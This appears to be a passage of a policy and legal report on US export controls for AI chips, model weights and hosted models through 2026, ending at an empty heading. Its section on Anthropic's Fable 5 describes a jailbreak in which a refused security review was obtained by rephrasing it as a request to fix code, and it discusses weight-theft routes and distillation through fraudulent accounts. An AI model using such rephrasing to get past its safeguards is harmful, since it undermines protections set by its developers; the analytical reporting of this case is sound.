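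An average of 62 days is still under the 90-day limit, but it probably understates the delays. The average includes only applications that BIS has finished processing, so one that has been waiting for 18 months doesn't yet affect it. Some members of the US-China Business Council had applications pending for one to two years. The council surveyed only 31 companies, all selling to China, so their experience is not typical of all exporters. However, delays also affect sales to allies. Transport Topics cites industry data showing that licences for chips going to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

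WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reports a cause of delay that isn't in the regulations. A current employee and two former employees told NPR that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, personally screens every application because he is afraid of making a wrong decision. In the same article, Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, says she thinks its leadership is unsure which direction policy should take. In 2025, a spokesperson defended the slower pace by saying that BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raise grave national security questions.

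The bureau has apparently handled some applications faster. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals for those chips. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are compatible, because an official who personally controls every application can delay most of them and speed up a few.

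### Criteria and presumptions

ECRA gives BIS few criteria for individual decisions. The most specific one, also in section 4815, is that BIS must assess a proposed export's effect on the US defence industrial base and deny the licence if the effect would be significantly negative. The statute recognises three kinds of harm:

- Less availability of an American-made item that the Defense Department or another agency is likely to acquire for national security, or that goes into producing such an item.
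- Less production in the United States of an item that came out of federally funded national security research.
- Fewer jobs for Americans whose knowledge and skills are necessary to keep making items that the Defense Department or another agency is likely to acquire.

The applicant has to supply the information for this assessment. The test would not by itself prevent a sale that helped a Chinese company train a better model, so long as the sale did not harm American production and supply for national security. To control such sales, BIS relies on its broader powers to protect national security and foreign policy, under which it sets review policies for particular items and destinations.

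A department that wants to stop a sale can simply cite a presumption of denial where one applies, but under a presumption of approval it has to find a problem with the particular buyer or use. Case-by-case review gives the departments and the chair of the Operating Committee the most discretion, because the departments have to argue from the facts.

None of the policies guarantees a result, but a presumption of denial comes close to a ban when BIS applies it strictly. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS reported only 16 new licences to companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of its 2025 reporting year.

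### The January 2026 rule for the H200

Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications for China and Macau case by case only if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits, according to manufacturers' specifications.

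| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wanted to put H200s in a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier would still face a presumption of denial.

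**Supply in the United States.** The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sales will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Taken literally, this second promise is hard to keep when a foundry is fully booked. Every wafer processed for China then displaces another, and the exporter would have to show that none of the displaced wafers was meant for an American user. BIS does not explain how it would check this.

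The 50 per cent cap limits the total processing performance (TPP) that an exporter may send to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the model's first American sale to the date of the application. The introduction to the rule describes the cap as a limit on the number of chips, but the binding text sets it in TPP. For a single model, the two give the same result.

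Suppose a manufacturer has sold 500,000 chips of one model to American companies, which installed 100,000 of them in data centres abroad. Only the other 400,000 count, so the cap for China and Macau is 200,000. If the manufacturer has already exported 120,000 there, it can apply for another 80,000. Selling 40,000 more chips for use in the United States would raise the cap by 20,000, but only for a new application, because the count stops on the day the manufacturer applies.

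The cap therefore allows one chip for China for every two in the United States, or a third of the combined total. The count is cumulative, so an older model can have a high cap even after Americans have stopped buying it. But a model designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, has a cap of zero under this policy. The rule is less clear about unused licences. If the manufacturer in the example had exported nothing and filed two applications for 150,000 chips each, either would fit under the cap, but the two together would exceed it by 100,000. The limit is on aggregate exports, so BIS should count the two applications together.

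**Remote users.** The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and protects the site. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not have access. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to pass on the weights of a model trained on them to any user not named in the application, unless BIS authorises it.

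**Testing.** Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter claimed. It may test a sample from each batch. The tests must take place in the United States, and the laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

Testing can establish that a crate contains H200s and not something faster, but BIS has to learn who will log in to them in Shenzhen mostly from the buyer, through the exporter. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but Mondaq reports that it completed only 54 pre-licence checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year.

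### What BIS has licensed and what Nvidia has shipped

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licensing figures public on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 per cent. The requests were made between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The 26 per cent is a share of chips, so it is not comparable with the 85 per cent approval rate for 2023, which counts applications of any size. Some of the requested chips may also have been awaiting a decision.

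Approvals varied greatly from buyer to buyer. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of about 950,000 chips requested. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were approved for all the chips they requested, 150,000 in Tencent's case.

The committee objects that the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Alibaba was not formally on that list when BIS approved its licences, but Tencent had been on it since January 2025. The January rule does not mention the Pentagon's list. It excludes "military end users" as the EAR define them, which is a separate category, so BIS could approve exports to Tencent without breaking its own rule. A House committee had already approved a bill in January 2026 to let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to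 China advances out of committee* (2026).

Very few of these approvals led to deliveries at first. Shepardson and Freifeld report that by May 2026 BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but none had received any. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

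By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which requires its own permission to import the chips and has encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. On 21 August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries had been made under Chinese import licences, and that the buyers had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland.

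Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia can't have booked most of the 600,000 as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion for all of them would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's normal price.

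### Payments and investment commitments

The government has also sought money or investment in return for approving exports. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308, a similar chip, in China. Officials had assured Nvidia in July that they would grant licences for the H20, and the company had been waiting for them since. Later in August, Nvidia said the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation.

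In December 2025 President Trump agreed to H200 sales and announced a larger share for the United States, 25 per cent. The government then used a different legal form, and in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, with exemptions for chips intended for American data centres and several other domestic uses. The text of BIS's January rule does not provide for any payment, although Eastland and Ford attribute a 25 per cent cut of revenue to it.

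The licensing rule brings H200 chips bound for China under the tariff. A factory in Taiwan makes the H200, and Nvidia could ship it straight to China. But BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips that are tested in the United States and exported from there, so the chips must enter the country first, and the tariff applies when they do. On a chip with a declared import value of $20,000, the tariff is $5,000. The earlier arrangement would have taken $3,000 from a sale at the same price.

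Such payments face two main legal objections. Section 4815 provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports. The charge depended on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of the port services the exporter used, so the Court considered it a tax.

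The 2025 arrangement looks vulnerable to both objections. The companies needed the licences, and payment seems to have been a condition of getting them. The phrase "in connection with" is broad enough to cover such a deal, though the government could say that the companies agreed to it voluntarily and that they owed a share of their sales, not a fee for considering their applications. A share of export revenue also depends on the value of the exports, as the harbour charge did, and pays for no service to the exporter.

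The tariff is easier to defend. Customs collects it on imports, whether or not anyone has applied for an export licence, and the constitutional ban covers taxes on exports. The tariff's legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against many of Trump's other tariffs concerned a different statute, on emergency economic powers.

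Its weakness is that the government requires the import that it then taxes. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls largely on chips that are only passing through the country. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, and if they cannot reclaim this one, it works much like a tax on exports. The government can reply that testing the chips in the United States serves a separate security purpose. This is true, though an American laboratory could presumably test them in Taiwan. A court would probably uphold the tariff if it looked only at the tariff's form, but might not if it considered how the tariff works with the licensing rule. The companies best placed to sue have little reason to, because the arrangement lets them sell their chips.

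Licences for the Gulf states have come with investment commitments instead. According to Tom's Hardware, the licences that Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras received in 2025 for exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar of chips bought. The government does not receive this money, so the requirement is hard to call a fee or a tax. BIS may attach conditions to licences, but section 4815 does not mention foreign investment, and an investment condition has less to do with export control than a condition on who may use the chips. Negotiating each commitment separately also slows licensing.

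In March 2026 officials discussed making such commitments part of a general scheme. According to press reports, the requirements would have become stricter as orders grew, and governments whose countries wanted the largest quantities might have had to invest in the United States. The Commerce Department did not adopt the scheme, and its November rule has no tiers based on order size.

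## Controls on model weights

The Shanghai company in the earlier example rents chips in Malaysia to train its own model. It could skip the training if it obtained the weights of a finished American model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written only one control specifically for weights, ECCN 4E091, and has never enforced it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the BIS rule that also set up the country tiers for chips, added this code to the control list.

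BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures, and competitors can reverse-engineer much of the rest, but the weights come only from an expensive training run. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make a biological weapon, for example.

### Which models the code covered

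The code applied to unpublished models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). BIS explained how to count them with the simplest kind of network, a single layer in which every input connects to every output:

Training operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training items, which for a language model are tokens, or fragments of words. For each token, the network multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes another four operations per weight. A model with 1 trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. About 25,000 H100s could do this in four months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed.

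Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, but collecting and sorting the data does not. If more than 10 per cent of the operations involve unpublished data generated by a single other model, BIS requires the developer to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it as well.

Suppose a company trains a small model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a fifth of them involve text generated by a larger, closed model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the code covers the small model. If only 5 per cent of the operations involved generated text, the total would stay at 3 × 10²⁵. The rule works best when one company owns both models, because an outsider who trains on a rival's outputs usually doesn't know how much computation went into the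 rival's model and doesn't want to declare it.

### Who could receive the weights

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 listed allies and partners. It reasoned that a single diversion could be permanent, because a terrorist group that got one copy could keep using the model and pass it on.

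A licence exception let companies from the listed countries receive weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. They had to store the weights in a facility that met three of the security standards BIS had written for authorised data centres.

| Recipient of the weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| British company in London | No licence if storage meets the standards |
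| American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence if storage meets the standards |
| Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company's subsidiary in London | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| American company's data centre in Shanghai | Licence, with no exception available |

BIS also limited the licence requirement's effect on foreign staff. Showing weights to a foreign engineer can be a deemed export, but the requirement did not apply to permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the listed countries. An Indian engineer with a permanent job in San Francisco could keep working on her employer's model, for example, but a visiting researcher might have needed a licence.

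BIS warned cloud companies but did not require them to get a licence. It told American providers to treat the training of a 4E091 model as a red flag if the customer had a parent company outside the listed countries, and to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. A provider that did not ask risked liability for aiding a violation.

### Weights trained abroad

BIS extended the control to foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule. The rule treated a data centre as a "plant" that produces weights, and the chips as major components of that plant. If the chips were subject to the EAR and fell under one of the listed codes, any 4E091 weights produced with them were also subject to the EAR, wherever the developer was based.

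A French company that trained such a model in Paris on H100s would thus have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on chips outside American control would not have removed the requirement, because later changes did not alter the status of the weights. BIS justified this reach by saying that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The rule even required a Chinese developer that had used such chips to get a licence before handing over a model inside China, though BIS had no realistic way to make it apply for one.

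### What the code left out

**Published weights.** The EAR do not apply to published technology and software. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* attributes the exclusion of open-weight models to this rule, since their developers put the weights online for anyone to download. BIS also gave policy reasons. Open weights let small groups study safety and build products such as translation tools, and BIS judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It knew of no open model whose training had reached 10²⁶ operations.

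A developer needed a licence to send its weights to a hospital in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it. But the developer could publish the same weights on a public website without a licence, and anyone, including the hospital, could then download them. Closing this gap would have meant restricting publication, which would have raised the same free-speech objections as earlier controls on code.

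**Closed models behind the best published one.** BIS saw no point in guarding a model if a better one was available for nothing, so it let the threshold rise:

Effective threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and P

P is the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matches the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. If somebody published a model for which P was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company could have freed many American models from control by publishing a strong enough model.

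BIS described this exclusion as covering "less powerful" models, but the control list compares models by the number of operations used to train them. An unusually efficient closed model might therefore have been better than any published model and still have been excluded from the controls. To give companies some certainty, BIS also provided that P would not fall as training methods improved.

**Further training of a published model.** Users often adapt open models, and BIS did not want a modest amount of extra training to bring them under control. The allowance was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of P, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control list itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵, and ArentFox Schiff uses that.)

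| P | 25 per cent of P | Further training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

If a published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and P is also 3 × 10²⁶, a company could add 7 × 10²⁵ operations and sell the resulting weights abroad without publishing them or needing a licence. If it added 8 × 10²⁵, it would exceed the allowance and the code would cover its version. The 10 per cent figure for generated data does not affect this calculation.

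### Abandoned in 2025, removed in 2026

Exporters had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department issued a press release that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, announced a plan to rescind and replace the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

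ECCN 4E091 stayed in the EAR until 19 November 2026, when the rule on remote access to chips removed it along with the rest of the framework. People often date the rescission to May 2025, but the government only announced it then, in a press release, which cannot remove a regulation. The promised notice took eighteen months to appear.

A company that sent controlled weights to Brazil in early 2026 without a licence was therefore breaking the regulations as written, although BIS had publicly said it would not enforce them. If BIS had reversed its position, the company would have had a strong defence. Still, Pillsbury writes that companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a "rule". Companies had until 15 January 2026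 to meet the storage standards, but BIS dropped the whole scheme eight months before that deadline.

### What can still reach a transfer of weights

Removing the code did not take weights outside the EAR. Unpublished weights in the United States, or of American origin, are still subject to the regulations, most likely as EAR99 items, which usually need no licence. A licence requirement then depends on the recipient and the use:

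- Sending weights to a company on the Entity List usually needs a licence.
- Part 744 restricts any item if the sender knows that it will help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China.
- Embargoes on countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea cover nearly all technology.
- BIS can write to a single developer, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026 over access to its hosted models.

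The conditions on H200 sales and the November 2026 rule on data centres also affect some models, but only through the chips used to train or run them.

The published rules leave a large gap. They allow an American developer to send the weights of its best model to an ordinary software company in Shanghai without a licence, provided the company is not on a restricted-party list and the developer knows of no forbidden use. The same company could not receive a single H100 without a licence. In practice no leading developer would send the weights, because they are its most valuable asset. BIS could also intervene by letter if it heard of the plan in time.

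### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS called the number of training operations "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and offered to consider better measures as they appeared. The measure has considerable advantages. For a given architecture, models generally improve with more training computation. Developers set a computing budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. Tests of dangerous capabilities come after training, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also spared nearly all developers, since very few companies could afford to reach it in early 2025.

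BIS wrote that some models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities", but that controlling their weights would achieve nothing because the weights were stored around the world and foreign suppliers had equivalents. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations marked roughly where BIS thought control was still possible. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that models become dangerous at that threshold.

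Even so, the threshold was becoming outdated before exporters had to comply with it. On 20 January 2025, five days after BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 added to this total, but surely far too little to reach the threshold.

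Such efficiency gains are a long-standing trend. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate held, a developer in November 2026 would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ in January 2025. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall below a fixed threshold, and lowering the threshold would subject many more developers to the controls.

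Under the chip rules, a data centre that gives Chinese customers 757 H100s stays just below the November 2026 limit. On the assumptions used above, those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly three times as many as were used to train V3.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, further weakens the link between computation and ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 samples, most of them worked answers from R1. One with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks, and did better than the same model had done when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. BIS had foreseen this and wrote its rule on generated data in response. But the rule counts the computation used to train the model that generated the data only if that model's weights are unpublished, and DeepSeek had published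 R1's.

Developers can also get better answers from the same weights by letting the model compute for longer before it replies, and this computation doesn't count as training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was clearly more capable. Defenders of the control have a partial answer, which is that a thief who wants these better results for many users needs a great many chips, so the chip controls still limit what he can do with the weights.

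ECCN 4E091 is harder to defend on biology, because it had no lower threshold for biological models. BIS's own example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. Such models can be far smaller than general ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

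### Why weights are hard to contain

A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. The transfer doesn't go through customs, and the model's owner may not notice it. Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a public forum, and Meta never regained control of them.

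Licensing does little to prevent the theft of weights. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the supply chain, and defined five levels of security against them. They thought that defending against the most capable states would take years of further investment. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard with more than 100 security measures. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days to transfer, which gives defenders time to notice. But the standard does not aim to stop state-backed programmes that target the company specifically, which are the thieves that matter most for export controls.

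Employees with access to model weights could also try to steal them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, though the files he copied concerned Google's chips and data centres rather than weights.

A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers without obtaining the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic had a reason to publicise them because it has long argued for tighter export controls. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much the three companies gained. ECCN 4E091 would not have prevented the alleged activity, because it controlled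 weights and BIS expressly left access to hosted models free of new restrictions.

Finally, a model comparable to a controlled one may soon be available to everyone. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and in October 2025, using a different measure, by about three months on average. Benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are, particularly if developers trained them with the tests in mind. On either estimate, a closed model would have stayed controlled for only a limited time, because BIS's exclusion ended the control once a published model caught up.

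### What delay is worth

BIS wanted model weights to spread in stages, so that governments and developers could study each generation and prepare safeguards before its weights were widely available. It did not promise to contain them permanently. A delay of a few months can help. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, for example, its developer can give the makers of browsers and operating systems early access so that they can fix the flaws it finds. The delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare, and the rule did not require anyone to do so.

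The controls would also have imposed little burden. Leading developers sell access to their models and seldom hand over the weights, so a presumption of denial restricted something they rarely did. They send weights abroad mainly to run models closer to foreign customers, and the licence exception let American companies do so if they stored the weights securely.

Those storage standards were arguably the most useful part of the control, because good security makes theft harder whether or not anyone applies for a licence. But BIS imposed them through a licence exception, so they covered only weights that left the country. A developer that kept its weights on a server in California had no security duty under the rule, although a thief could also copy them from there.

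## Controls on access to hosted models

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule left foreigners free to use hosted models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two such models by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic.

### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter from BIS tells a company that specified exports now need a licence. It binds only the company that receives it, while most licence requirements bind everyone who exports a given item. BIS can send these letters under several sections of part 744 of the EAR, each dealing with a particular forbidden use or user, such as a supercomputer in China or a foreign military-intelligence service. The ground for a letter is an unacceptable risk of that use. The item need not be on the control list, so a letter can cover something that anyone else may export without a licence.

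The requirement takes effect at once. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments. It does not necessarily consult other departments either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters need no formal approval from State, Defense or Energy (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments can, however, review individual licence applications, even one to send a single server to Malaysia.

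BIS does not publish the letters, and outsiders usually learn of one when the recipient discloses it. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that it had received a letter requiring licences to sell the A100 and H100 in China. About six weeks later, the first chip rule imposed similar requirements on the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes this sequence of private letters followed by broader public restrictions as common.

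A government letter stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The National Law Review notes that the only public record of the letter is Nvidia's own filing, in which the company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government published nothing when it reversed its position that July.

Secrecy and speed can be useful. A public proposal gives buyers time to stockpile, and a published rule may reveal what the government knows about a suspect customer. A letter also lets BIS restrict a product like the H20 that falls just outside the published limits. But a letter to one company does not restrict its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS treats similar companies alike.

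### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out or assist cyber operations. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. The president had earlier dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

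Anthropic released its two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later, on 9 June, before the agencies' deadline for the framework. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and was meant to refuse most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws.

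At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required an individual licence before Anthropic could export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

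Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter explained how to apply for a licence through BIS's ordinary online system. That system suits a sale to a named buyer for a stated use. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have used it for a public service with hundreds of millions of users, most of whose purposes it could not know in advance.

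On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant. The letter did not relax the licence requirement for Fable 5.

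Anthropic announced on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Statements from Anthropic and Lutnick show that the licence requirement for both models ended on 30 June. Some accounts describe only a partial reversal, which fits the earlier letter of 26 June. The confusion probably comes from Mythos 5, which was never on general release. On 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing wider access with the government. In late July the National Law Review described it as limited to approved US institutions. If the controls had ended entirely, these limits depended on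 what Anthropic had agreed with officials. The government has not published the terms on which it lifted the requirement.

### How serious the bypass was

The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model so that it does something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found one for Fable 5. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with officials. Kessler would not confirm this to Congress. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

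The government's fullest public account came from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take weeks.

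Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown. The company wrote that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also disputes that it refused to cooperate. According to the think tank CEPA, the company says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

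Anthropic had privately shown the report to Katie Moussouris, an outside security researcher, who supported the company's view of the technique. She said the Amazon team took open-source code with known flaws, added some new ones and asked several models for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but the team got the help it wanted when it asked the models to "fix this code" instead. She concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity because defenders make such requests every day.

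Anthropic disclosed on 30 June that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

This is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, though most of it comes from Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved on a harder target. A weak model can match a strong one on an easy task, so the comparison does not show what Fable 5 would have done with the same prompt on the software of a bank or a power grid. Anthropic answers that its safeguards have several layers and that it deliberately set them to block many harmless requests, so a small bypass reaches only the harmless requests near the edge of what is blocked.

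Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability the user gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, this jailbreak would score very low on capability gained. It might score higher on discoverability, because anybody could think of asking a model to fix code. The two sides may therefore have agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether an easy bypass of a powerful model is alarming before anyone has used it to do harm.

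Anthropic changed its safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers disagreed with the apparent basis for the order, which was that the old safeguards were weak. The government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account.

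Relations between the two sides were already poor. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and at the time the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It is reasonable to suspect a grudge, although the government lifted the order within three weeks and also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

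### Whether a hosted model is "technology"

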